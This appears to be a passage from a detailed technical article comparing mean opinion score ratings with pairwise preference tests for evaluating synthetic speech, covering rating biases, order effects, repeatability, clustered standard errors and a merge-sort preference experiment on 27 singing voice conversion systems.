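Under this model, all listeners use the same scale and their scores differ only by random noise. Real listeners use different scales, but their scores can still contain useful information beyond the order of the items. Wang and Shah (2020) proved this in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, contrary to the common view that only the order can be trusted. Their result holds even if each rater distorts the scale arbitrarily, as long as the rater always gives a better item a higher score.

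In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer sees both items, so anyone limited to rankings can only guess at random which is better. Suppose the items are truly worth 4 and 7. Reviewer P would score them 1 and 5, and reviewer Q would score them 6 and 8. If P gets the worse item, the scores are 1 and 8, and the better item leads by 7 points. If P gets the better item, the scores are 5 and 6, and the worse item leads by 1 point. Choosing the item with the higher score is right in one case and wrong in the other, so it is no better than guessing.

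Wang and Shah's method is also partly random, but it is more likely to choose the higher-scoring item when the gap between the scores is larger. The probability is (1 + w)/2, where w rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. If w = gap/(1 + gap), the method chooses the better item 94% of the time when P gets the worse item and 25% of the time when P gets the better one, or 59% on average.

It beats the coin however the reviewers distort their scales. The better item's leads in the two cases add up to 7 − 1 = 6 points. This sum always equals the extra points P would give the better item (5 − 1 = 4) plus the extra points Q would give it (8 − 6 = 2), both of which are positive by assumption. So a misleading gap is always smaller than the correct gap in the other case.

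The theorem has little bearing on the choice between a MOS test and a preference test. In a preference test each listener hears both clips, and under the theorem's basic assumptions, which exclude random noise, a single comparison would always give the right answer. A five-point scale also breaks the theorem's assumption about scores, because a listener can give two clips of different quality the same mark. Researchers who compare two average scores are not using the theorem's randomized method, and Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule, such as choosing the higher score, can beat a coin flip in every case. The theorem is still a good argument against discarding the sizes of scores a researcher already has. The Mechanical Turk experiments instead test whether people make fewer errors when they compare than when they score.

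### How ratings go wrong

Collecting more judgments averages out random noise but not bias. One bias in ratings is contraction, listeners' tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. In *ODAQ* (2024), a collection of listening-test results for processed audio rated from 0 to 100, the lowest average was 10.6, and most of the scores above 95 belonged to the hidden original recordings. Contraction also appears in the experiment with 27 speech systems discussed later. It does little harm if it shrinks the noise in the same proportion as the gaps between systems, but it reduces statistical power if it shrinks the gaps more.

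Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages*, found that scores for different processing methods were much closer together among older listeners than among younger ones. They asked 40 listeners in their twenties and 67 aged 60 to 95 to rate clips of film and television dialogue, one at a time on a 0–100 scale, after different methods had reduced the background sound. Among the younger listeners, the largest difference between two of the four main methods was 21.9 points. In the older groups, the same difference was at most 8.4 points, even among people with normal hearing, who rated clean speech about as highly as the younger listeners did. If individual ratings were equally noisy in both cases, detecting the smaller difference would take nearly seven times as many ratings.

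The older listeners may have used less of the scale, or the methods may have sounded more alike to them. Seventeen of the 67 rated much as the younger listeners did, and these included people with and without hearing loss, so hearing loss does not explain the pattern. Some crowdsourcing researchers remove listeners whose ratings span a narrow range. Torcoli and colleagues warn that this would bias a test if those listeners do hear smaller differences. A preference test could help settle the question. If older listeners chose the same clips as younger ones just as consistently, their narrower range of ratings would come from how they use the scale.

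Range-equalising bias occurs when listeners spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever the quality of the clips. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a large MOS test of 187 systems, including natural speech. They then had new listeners rate only the best half of the systems, and did the same with the best quarter, eighth and sixteenth. The top 11 systems received no ratings of 1 in the original test but many when listeners heard only those 11. The largest drop in a system's score was 1.28 points, although its clips had not changed.

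| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 2 |
| 93 | 128 | 11 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 |

The number of ratings cannot explain the increase, because the test with 93 systems had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still found more differences. Part of the increase may come from the correction for multiple comparisons, which is stricter in a larger test if it counts every pair. But the distributions of the ratings show that listeners did spread their ratings over more of the scale.

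Range equalising makes scores from different tests incomparable, but it can be useful within one test, where leaving out the bad systems helps to separate a few good ones. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a pairwise comparison as the extreme case of this narrowing, since the listener has only two clips to tell apart. They also cite Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech model that scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The tests differed in many ways, so the decline proves nothing by itself, but it is what one would expect if competing systems had improved.

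Labels and instructions also change the scores. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) describes listeners whose training introduced certain muffled clips as "anchors", the deliberately poor clips in a MUSHRA test. These listeners rated the clips substantially lower when they were used as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled clips. The paper also cites a finding that English speakers, unlike German speakers, tend to bunch together the two lowest ratings on the MUSHRA scale. In speech synthesis, Kirkland and colleagues often could not tell from published papers whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. When they ran several tests on the same clips, changing the scale's increments or the instructions changed the MOS of some systems.

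### The same clips in different orders

These effects would matter less if they moved all systems up or down together. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, showed that the ranking can change as well. They took 50 sentences spoken by three well-known text-to-speech models, FastSpeech 2, Tacotron 2 and VITS, and by a person. They then ran more than ten MOS tests on the same 200 clips, varying who listened and what the instructions were. Each system received about 450 ratings per test. Four of the tests differed only in the instructions:

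| Instructions | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate naturalness, labels only | 3.11 | 3.16 | **3.40** | 4.28 |
| Rate naturalness, labels explained | 3.06 | **3.23** | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Rate distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | **3.98** | 4.57 |
| Rate naturalness, with a list of faults to consider | 2.96 | **3.10** | 2.95 | 3.89 |

VITS led by 0.78 points when listeners rated distortion, but came last when they were given a list of criteria that included fluency, intonation and noise. VITS plausibly sounds clean but has less natural intonation, in which case the instructions determine which system wins. Preference tests have the same problem, because listeners may find one system less distorted and the other more natural.

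Some of the other changes may be due to chance. Third place in the last row depends on a difference of 0.01. Each test on Prolific also used only nine listeners, so the 450 ratings per system are far from independent. Chiang and colleagues ran another Prolific test with American listeners and the same explained labels, and VITS came first, with 3.12 to Tacotron 2's 3.02. The stated difference is that the test in the table also required listeners to have English as their first language, but using nine different listeners could be enough to change the winner.

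The choice of listeners had a large effect on Mechanical Turk too. Workers with good records on the site rated both VITS and the human recordings 3.74, and put FastSpeech 2 ahead of Tacotron 2. The researchers then screened 90 such workers with ten pairs of clips, one human and one synthetic, and asked which was more natural. More than half did not consistently choose the human clip. When only the 29 best workers rated the speech, the human recordings led VITS by 0.20 points, Tacotron 2 beat FastSpeech 2, and all differences between the three models were significant.

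The screening test was a preference test, so its results also show that comparisons do not protect against inattentive or poorly equipped listeners. If half of the answers are random, a true win rate of 58% becomes 54%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from about 300 to 1,200. A MOS gap also halves if half of the ratings are random, so the number of ratings needed rises at least fourfold.

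### Order effects and near-ties

Listeners hear the two clips in a pair one after the other, so the order can affect their judgment. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured this effect with pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts. One group heard the answers in a synthetic voice and another read them. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100, then chose one or declared a tie. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher on average. The effect did not differ significantly between speech and text, so it seems to come from presenting the answers in sequence rather than from hearing them. Participants were judging what the answers said, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people judge how a voice sounds.

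On a five-point scale, 2.6 points out of 100 would be about 0.1, half of the gap between the invented systems A and B. If B always played second, two equal systems would split about 53 to 47 in B's favour, and with roughly 1,100 comparisons a typical result would be statistically significant. Playing each system second in half of the comparisons removes almost all of this bias. With a true gap of 0.2, B would win 58.5% of comparisons when it played second and 52.7% when it played first, which averages to 55.6%, the same as without any order effect.

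If the researcher records the order of the clips, an analyst comparing systems can correct for it by calculating a win rate for each order and averaging the two. Broukhim and colleagues recommend continuous ratings for audio partly because they think analysts cannot correct a two-way choice for order afterwards. Their objection does hold for a single answer, since nobody can tell whether one listener chose B for its quality or its position. Letting people replay the clips may also help. In the audio group, participants went back to the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials.

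The order in which the clips are played matters most when they are nearly equal in quality. If the order gives one clip an advantage of 0.1 points, a 50% win rate moves by about three percentage points and a 90% win rate by about one. Listeners who have to guess may favour the second clip or one of the buttons, but this does not favour either system if the order is random.

A "no preference" button removes many of these guesses. In the audio group, the two ratings differed by 3.9 points on average when participants declared a tie and by 27.9 when they chose a winner. Participants evidently used the button for near-ties, which was the assumption behind the earlier calculation of its benefits. However, they had just rated both answers, which may have made them more consistent than listeners in an ordinary preference test.

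Listeners can also declare too many ties. If impressions follow a bell curve and listeners declare a tie whenever the difference they hear falls below a threshold, the test needs the fewest comparisons when about 46% of answers are ties, about a fifth fewer than under forced choice. Beyond that point, listeners start to withhold real preferences, and the advantage over forced choice disappears at about 78% ties. With even more ties, forced choice would need fewer comparisons.

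## Which test gives steadier results when it is repeated?

A researcher can also measure the noise in a listening test directly by running the same test twice and comparing the results. Camp and colleagues did this for both kinds of test. They searched Google's listening tests from September 2021 to September 2022 for triplets, each made up of one preference test between two systems and a separate MOS test of each system, all on the same test set.

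The researchers divided the triplets into four groups, according to whether only the preference test, only the two MOS tests, both or neither had shown a significant difference at the 1% level. They took ten triplets from each group, because a random sample might have consisted mostly of pairs on which one method happened to do well. Some MOS tests belonged to more than one triplet, so the 40 triplets contained 113 tests instead of 120. The researchers repeated all 113 in October and November 2022.

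The second run used the same clips, questions and answer scales. The average test had 966 items, with one judgment per item. MOS listeners rated how natural a clip sounded on Google's nine-point scale, while preference listeners said which of two clips sounded better on the graded seven-point scale. About 60% of the tests were in varieties of English and the rest were in six other languages. A preference test plays two clips per judgment, so it takes about as much listening as two MOS tests but yields half as many answers.

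| Result compared between the two runs | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score for a pair of systems | 0.975 ± 0.02 | 0.809 ± 0.11 |
| MOS gap for the same pair | 0.835 ± 0.10 | 0.596 ± 0.21 |
| MOS of a single system | 0.956 ± 0.02 | 0.896 ± 0.05 |
| MOS gap for randomly paired systems | 0.945 ± 0.04 | 0.893 ± 0.07 |

The first column measures how closely the results of the two runs follow a straight line, and the second measures only how similarly the runs order the pairs or systems. The preference test gave steadier results on both measures. Its lead is clear in the first column but less certain in the second, where the 95% intervals overlap and a rough direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.08.

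### Why a single MOS repeats so well

It may seem odd that the MOS of one system repeats almost as well as a preference score, while the gap between two such scores repeats much worse. The reason is that a correlation depends on how much the systems differ as well as on the noise. If the true scores have a standard deviation of T and each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of E, the expected correlation between runs is

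T² / (T² + E²)

The two runs of a MOS test differed by 0.068 points on average. If the noise is normally distributed, its standard deviation in a single run (E) is about 0.06 points. The correlation of 0.956 between the runs then implies that the true scores of Google's systems had a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, nearly five times E.

Subtracting one MOS from another combines the noise of both tests, which raises E to about 0.085. The systems that Google chose to compare were also similar, and a correlation of 0.835 implies that their true gaps had a spread of only about 0.19 points. When Camp and colleagues instead paired each system with a random one, the noise stayed the same but the gaps grew. The difference between two randomly paired systems has twice the T² and twice the E² of a single MOS, so the correlation should return to the single-test figure of 0.956. The measured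 value was 0.945. A researcher testing whether a new model beats its predecessor is usually comparing two similar systems, as in the second row of the table.

Scores also held steady over the year, changing by an average of 0.015 ± 0.021 points. This is consistent with the range-equalising bias because each of these MOS tests contained only one system, so no other system could shift its score. ADAPT Centre's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* describes four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 Blizzard Challenge with different mixtures of systems, and in those experiments a system's score did depend on the others in the test.

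### How 1,000 ratings can be worth 149

Standard errors calculated in the usual way underestimated how much the results would change when the Google tests were repeated. For MOS, the usual formula predicted an average difference of 0.024 points between runs, but the actual difference was 2.83 times as large. For preference tests, the actual difference was 1.67 times as large as predicted.

The usual formula for the standard error treats judgments as independent, but each listener's ratings all depend on how lenient that listener is. A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating each listener's judgments as a group.

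Suppose k listeners give m ratings each, and single ratings have a standard deviation of σ. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between listeners. One listener's average then has two sources of variance. Leniency contributes ρσ², however many clips that person rates, and everything else contributes (1 − ρ)σ²/m. Averaging over k listeners divides the total by k, which gives

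variance of the MOS = σ²/(km) × [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The first factor is the usual formula for km independent ratings. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger the grouping makes the variance. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the same expression to calculate how many extra students a trial needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to a treatment.

With 50 listeners, 20 ratings from each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7. The 1,000 ratings therefore carry as much information as about 149 independent ones (1,000/6.7). If σ is 1 point, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.032, but the correct value is 0.082.

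| Listeners | Ratings each | Total ratings | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 12.7 | 157 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Twice as many ratings from the same 50 people add the equivalent of only eight independent ratings, and no number of extra ratings could take the total above 50/0.3, or 167. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 200 people triples their value. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, likewise found that giving each listener fewer tasks could make results significantly more reproducible at no extra cost. (A researcher who pays for screening and training each new listener would face some extra cost.)

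A ρ of 0.3 is somewhat high but not extreme. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports 660 ratings, from 1 to 5, of audio that two models had adjusted in response to written requests. Differences between listeners made up 21% of the variance that the models' average quality did not explain. At that level, the 1,000 ratings in the example would be worth about 198. Differences between requests made up another 19%. A direct comparison cancels both sources of variance. Together they make up about 40%, slightly more than the 36% above which a forced-choice test needs fewer clips than an unpaired MOS test. These shares may be different for speech ratings.

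The earlier sample sizes were for independent ratings, so they have to be multiplied by the design effect. Other refinements, such as correcting the bell-curve approximation that concerned Yasuda and Toda, matter much less in tests of this size.

### Resampling listeners instead of ratings

Calculating the design effect requires an estimate of ρ. Camp and colleagues also used the cluster bootstrap, which doesn't. An ordinary bootstrap draws 1,000 ratings at random from the 1,000 collected, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages them. After 10,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of these averages is the estimated standard error. The ordinary bootstrap gave the same results as the usual formula because it also treats the ratings as independent.

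The cluster bootstrap changes what the analyst draws:

1. Put all of each listener's ratings into one bundle.
2. Draw bundles at random, returning each one afterwards, until the new sample has as many ratings as the original. If the last bundle is too large, keep a random part of it.
3. Average the ratings in the new sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the standard deviation of the averages.

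The most lenient listener may appear three times in one sample and not at all in the next, so the averages vary as they would if the researcher had recruited different people. The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the items within each bundle. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes both methods and notes that the hierarchical one is more conservative.

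For Google's MOS tests, the cluster bootstrap predicted an average difference of 0.069 points between runs, and the design effect predicted 0.068, which matched the actual difference. For preference tests, they predicted 0.045 and 0.046, and the actual difference was 0.050. The researchers also checked whether large bundles of ratings would inflate the standard error by themselves. They shuffled the ratings among bundles of the same sizes, so that each bundle mixed ratings from different listeners, and the estimates fell almost to those of the ordinary bootstrap. The extra uncertainty therefore came from similarity among each listener's ratings.

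Clustering was less useful for predicting which individual preference tests would repeat badly. For MOS tests, the rank correlation between a test's standard error and how much its result changed when repeated rose from 0.07 with the usual formula to 0.38 with either clustered method. For preference tests, the correlation was 0.59 with the usual formula and slightly lower with clustering, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

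An understated standard error makes false positives more common. If it is 2.83 times too small, a test of two equal systems at the 5% level will give a significant result nearly half the time, and if it is 1.67 times too small, about a quarter of the time. Some of the significant results that Google used to sort the triplets were probably false positives, since ordinary t-tests don't account for differences between listeners.

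Ratings can be clustered by test item as well as by listener. In *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026), ten people judged 45 requests for changes to a synthetic voice, with three ratings for each request. The error bars in its results chart are clustered by request, so they account for the choice of requests but not the choice of people. The paper recommends larger studies with a model that accounts for both. This problem mattered little in the Google study because each test had nearly a thousand items, with one judgment for each.

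### Why the number of listeners matters more for MOS

In the MOS tests, results changed significantly more between runs when there were fewer listeners. Camp and colleagues found no such correlation for preference tests, and suggest that listeners agree more because a comparative scale is easier to interpret. A simpler explanation is also possible: a lenient listener is lenient towards both systems, so the leniency cancels in a comparison. The listener's tastes still affect the result, because someone who likes a brisk voice will keep choosing the faster system. The usual formula therefore also fails for preference tests, though by less.

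The researchers conclude that preference tests may suit studies that cannot recruit many people. This is plausible, but the evidence from the repeats is weaker than it sounds. The sample had 40 preference tests and 73 MOS tests, so a correlation of the same size would have been harder to detect among the preference tests. In the preference tests, too, clustered standard errors were larger when there were fewer listeners.

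### What if one group had rated both systems?

Google ran a separate MOS test for each system. This put the method at a disadvantage, because two groups of listeners can differ in leniency even when the systems are equal. If two separate tests like the one in the example each have 50 listeners who give 20 ratings each, the difference between the two MOS values has a standard error of about 0.116 points. If all 100 listeners instead rate ten clips from each system, the total is still 2,000 ratings, but each listener's leniency affects both systems equally, and the standard error falls to 0.037. The improvement would be smaller with real listeners, who also differ in which system they prefer.

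Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, repeated a test of this shared kind on five days, with new listeners each time. Listeners on Mechanical Turk rated noisy speech and the output of four noise-removal models. Agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.719 for the raw MOS values. It rose to 0.907 when the researchers subtracted the MOS of the noisy speech in the same run, because this corrected for generous groups that raised all the scores together. The best model led Model 3 by between 0.11 and 0.13 points in every run, while Models 2 and 3 were almost equal and changed places from run to run. In Google's separate tests, by contrast, the noise in a MOS gap was about 0.085 points. The sizes are not directly comparable because the two studies used different kinds of speech and different numbers of ratings, but a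 gap between two MOS values can evidently be very steady when the same people rate both systems.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for machine translation. It strongly recommends having the same rater judge all the systems' translations of an input, even when the rater sees only one translation at a time.

Listeners can also score several systems side by side, as they do in MUSHRA tests. Lechler, Moradi and Balic ran such a test on four codecs, which are programs that compress speech, and repeated it several months later (*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, 2025). Between the two runs, the average scores of individual clips had a correlation of 0.98 on Prolific and 0.99 on Mechanical Turk, and rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.94. High correlations are easier to reach in a test like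 this because codecs and a deliberately poor anchor differ far more in quality than a new speech model and its predecessor.

Comparison tests do not always repeat as well as Google's did. In *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021) had three groups compare original recordings with versions altered by codecs or background noise. Each of the 40 kinds of alteration received only 60 to 70 valid answers per run, on the same seven-point scale. Scores from the runs correlated at about 0.94, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86. One run's scores were visibly offset from the others, although a statistical model found no significant effect of the run. The researchers also checked 21 pairs of noise conditions for significant differences. The results agreed across all three runs for 71% of the pairs when a codec had processed the speech once, and for 86% when it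 had processed the speech twice.

### From repeatability to power

In *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity*, Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2020) distinguish reliability (giving stable results on repetition) from sensitivity (measuring small differences). If everyone marks every clip "excellent", the test is perfectly stable but detects no differences. Sensitivity gives a test its statistical power, and a correlation between runs does not measure sensitivity directly.

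As a rough estimate from the Google figures, the spread of the true scores was about 6.2 times the noise of one run in the preference tests and about 2.2 times for the MOS gaps. If both methods measured the same differences, a preference test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference equivalent to about 0.09 MOS points, while the two separate MOS tests would need a gap of about 0.24 for the same chance. The MOS tests would need about eight times as much data, from new listeners, to match the preference test.

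This factor of eight is very uncertain. The confidence intervals of the two correlations are consistent with values from about 1.5 to about 70, and the same calculation with the rank correlations gives about three. Ordinary correlations can depend heavily on a few pairs with large differences, and many of the pairs in this sample were close. The preference test still gives steadier results in each calculation, with the same number of clips played, but part of its advantage comes from the separate listener groups in the MOS tests.

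The preference tests also used graded answers. If forced choice had multiplied their noise variance by 1.57, the factor worked out earlier, the correlation would have fallen from 0.975 to about 0.96, still well above 0.835. Graded answers therefore seem unlikely to explain the result. The wording is harder to rule out, because MOS listeners judged naturalness and preference listeners judged which voice was better. People may be more consistent about one than the other, and outside researchers cannot check because the data are proprietary.

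Some listeners may have taken part in both runs, which would make the results agree more closely than if the second run had used entirely new people. Both runs also used the same clips, so any peculiarity of those clips would have affected both. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study tested six commercial text-to-speech systems with eight voices each, and 455 people made 13,649 comparisons. Half of the listeners chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would rather talk to.

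Girard and colleagues analysed the answers with a Bradley-Terry model that splits a clip's strength into parts for the system, the voice, the recording and the listener's view of that system. The model also allows for each listener's tendency to choose the first or second clip. It is a mixed-effects model, the type Camp and colleagues suggested for tests in which each clip receives several judgments. Voices within a system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems did. If a researcher tests one voice per system and repeats the test with the same voices, a system may win both times only because its voice happened to be a good one.

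## What happened when 27 systems went through both tests on a crowdsourcing budget?

Competition organisers may have to rank dozens of systems, and even 27 systems make 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs. In *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning*, Yasuda and Toda ran a preference test on 27 systems without paying for every pair. Listeners had already rated the same systems in a MOS test, so the two methods can be compared directly.

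The 27 systems came from a contest in voice conversion for singing, described in *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (Huang, Violeta and colleagues, 2023). They were 23 teams' entries, two baseline programs from the organisers, and natural recordings of the original singers and of the target singers. They had received 13,440 ratings for naturalness, a quarter from English listeners and the rest from Japanese. For the preference test, Yasuda and Toda recruited 321 Japanese listeners, who made 24,960 comparisons, choosing the more natural of two clips each time.

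### Sorting systems by listeners' choices

The algorithm, MERGE-RANK, comes from Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*. It follows merge sort, a standard way for a computer to put a list in order, but asks listeners which of two systems is better:

1. Split the 27 systems into two groups, split those groups again, and continue until each group contains one system.
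2. Merge the groups two at a time. Compare the weakest remaining system in one group with the weakest in the other, and put the loser next in the merged list, starting from the bottom. When one group runs out, put the rest of the other group on top.
3. For each pair that comes up, collect listeners' choices until a stopping rule names a winner or the pair reaches 240 comparisons. At 240, the system with more wins goes ahead.
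4. Once the whole list is in order, spend the rest of the budget on the pairs with the least certain results.

The saving comes from pairs the algorithm never tests. Suppose listeners have ranked C above A in one group and D above B in another. If A then loses to B, A ranks last, and listeners don't need to compare A with D because D has already beaten B. For 27 systems, the algorithm needs between 60 and 104 pairs, depending on the starting order.

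Yasuda and Toda started the merge sort from the MOS order, so it would have needed only 60 pairs if listeners' preferences had matched that order exactly. It needed 83, which they take as a sign that the two orders differed slightly, but 83 is closer to the roughly 97 pairs that a random starting order would have needed on average. However, a few badly placed systems can add many comparisons to a merge sort. The recordings of the target singers appear in ten of the 83 pairs because the algorithm repeatedly compared them with systems further down the MOS order.

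Skipping pairs is safe only if preferences are consistent, and Falahatgar and colleagues assume that the better of two systems does at least as well as the other against any weaker opponent. Entries T11, T17 and T19 may be an exception. T11 won 55% of its comparisons with T17, but against the much weaker T19, T17 won 90% and T11 only 79%. There are so many trios that one could show this pattern by chance.

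### When to stop asking

The stopping rule has two settings. The tolerance ε, here 0.0877, is how far a true win rate must be from 50% before naming the wrong winner counts as an error. The error rate δ, here 0.05, is the highest acceptable probability of such an error. If one system has won a share p of r comparisons, the algorithm stops when

√(ln(4r²/δ) / (2r)) − |p − 0.5| ≤ ε

The square root is a safety margin, which shrinks as answers come in. With these settings, the rule works out as follows:

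| Comparisons so far | Win rate needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 200 | 61% |

This rule needs 68 wins out of 100, while an ordinary significance test needs only 61. The rule has to be stricter because the algorithm checks the result after every answer, and each check is another chance to mistake a lucky run for a real preference.

The cap of 240 comparisons comes from the same two settings, through the formula ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Yasuda and Toda set the budget at 104 × 240 = 24,960 comparisons, so the sort was certain to finish even in the worst case. (The organisers of the 2025 contest reused the algorithm with a cap of 200, according to Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*.)

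These settings limit the error for each pair, not for the whole ranking. To guarantee the whole ranking, Falahatgar and colleagues tighten both settings as the list grows. For 27 systems and the same overall tolerance, this would raise the cap to about 15,000 comparisons per pair, roughly as many as the entire sort used.

Crowdsourcing required another change because the original algorithm waits for each answer before selecting the next pair, while on a crowdsourcing site many listeners work at once. If three listeners arrived together, a simple server would give them all the same pair, because that pair would remain the least certain until their answers came back. The modified version counts the pairs it has already sent out, so the three listeners are likely to get different ones.

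### Where the comparisons went

The sort finished after 15,248 comparisons. The stopping rule settled 36 pairs early, and the other 47 reached the cap. T12 beat T19 in 14 straight comparisons, the fewest after which the rule can stop. The remaining 9,712 comparisons, 39% of the budget, went mostly to close pairs. T18 and T19 were compared 663 times in all, with a win rate of 50%.

In at least six pairs, the extra comparisons changed which system was ahead. None of the six ended with a significant winner, so most of these changes hardly matter. The exception is between T02, one of the entries with the best MOS, and the baseline B01. T02 won only one of the first 18 comparisons, and the algorithm stopped and ranked B01 higher. By the end, T02 had won 54% of 331 comparisons, but the sort was already over, so the mistake stayed in the ranking.

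Yasuda and Toda attribute this to the 5% error rate they had accepted. But that rate is an upper limit, and chance is a poor explanation for this pair. If T02's true win rate were 54% and the answers were independent, T02 would win at most one of 18 comparisons about once in 50,000 tries. More likely, the answers were not independent, perhaps because a few listeners with the same strong dislike gave most of them. The stopping rule assumes independence, so it is least reliable when it stops after only a few answers.

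### Sixty-one pairs against fifty-nine

After all 24,960 comparisons, Yasuda and Toda checked the 83 pairs for significant differences, using a binomial test for the preferences and a Mann-Whitney test for the existing ratings.

| | MOS gap significant | MOS gap not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference significant | 47 (38 same winner, 9 opposite) | 14 | 61 |
| Preference not significant | 12 | 10 | 22 |
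| Total | 59 | 24 | 83 |

The preference test found two more significant pairs than the MOS test. Of the 26 pairs on which the tests disagreed about significance, 14 were significant only in the preference test and 12 only in the MOS test. One would expect this split from two equally sensitive tests, and the preference test also had 86% more judgments. The paper nevertheless presents the difference as an advantage of the preference test and attributes it to the absence of contraction bias.

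For a fairer comparison, Yasuda and Toda compared the tests at the point when the sort finished. By then, the preference test had used 15,248 comparisons, only 13% more judgments than the MOS test. They report that 36 pairs of systems differed significantly in the preference test, against 59 in the MOS test, and conclude that their preference test was less cost-effective.

The figure of 36 significant pairs looks like an undercount. It equals the number of pairs that the strict stopping rule settled early. The paper also lists each pair's win rate and number of comparisons when the algorithm chose a winner, and the comparisons total 15,248. Applying the paper's binomial test to these results gives 54 significant pairs, consisting of the 36 that stopped early and 18 that reached the cap. One of the 54 is B01's mistaken win over T02.

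The correction raises the number of differences found by the pairwise test from 36 to 54. The MOS test still found more, 59, with fewer judgments. Its savings are much larger when measured in clips, because each comparison uses two. Listeners heard 30,496 clips in the 15,248 comparisons, 2.3 times as many as in the MOS test.

Huang and colleagues paid more than ¥700,000, or about ¥14 per score, for the contest's 50,880 scores, which covered two tasks and two questions per clip. At that price, the 13,440 ratings cost about ¥185,000. The 15,248 comparisons would cost about ¥210,000 if listeners earned the same for a comparison as for a rating, and about ¥420,000 if they earned twice as much because each comparison involves two clips.

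### One rating serves many pairs

The paper does not explain why the MOS test did so well. The explanation that follows is an inference from its numbers.

A rating of T23 helps to compare it with every other system in the test, while a comparison of T23 with T06 counts only towards that pair, at least in Yasuda and Toda's analysis. Each system appears in about six of the 83 pairs on average, so each rating contributed to about six significance tests and each comparison to one.

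The MOS test therefore had far more data for each pair of systems. It collected about 498 ratings per system (the total divided by 27; Huang and colleagues give 480), or almost 1,000 for any pair. The preference test averaged 184 comparisons per pair by the time the sort finished.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 498 ratings per system, a MOS test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.18 points at the two-sided 5% level. With 184 comparisons, a preference test has the same chance of detecting a win rate of 60.3%. If a comparison is as noisy as the difference between two ratings, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.37 points, about twice the gap that the MOS test can detect.

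To match the MOS test, the comparisons would have to be much less noisy. With R ratings per system and c comparisons per pair, the two tests have equal power when the noise per clip in a comparison, as a fraction of the rating noise, equals

√(2c / (πR))

The formula gives the familiar 0.8 for two systems and equal numbers of clips, where c equals R, but it gives 0.49 for 184 comparisons and 498 ratings. Hardly any of the evidence from other tasks suggests that comparing items instead of rating them halves the noise.

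The formula also gives a rough estimate of how noisy the comparisons were. By the end of the experiment, each pair had an average of 301 comparisons, and the two methods found almost the same number of significant differences. Equal power at that point implies a noise ratio of about 0.62, close to the estimates for circles and piano notes on Mechanical Turk, so a single comparison may have been quite informative. That ratio would make the preference test the better choice for comparing only two systems, even when counting clips, but with 27 systems the reuse of ratings outweighed this advantage. The estimate depends on the two tests being otherwise alike, and they differed in several ways.

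### Was it a fair contest?

The choice of pairs probably put the preference test at a disadvantage. Sorting by comparisons requires testing each system directly against its neighbours in the final order, because no other comparisons can establish which of them ranks higher. At least 26 of the 83 pairs were therefore neighbours in the preference ranking, where win rates tend to be close to 50%. The 83 pairs also included some of the closest in MOS, because the first merges compared neighbours in the MOS order. On a random selection of the 351 pairs, both methods would have found a larger share of significant differences, and the increase would probably have been greater for the preference test.

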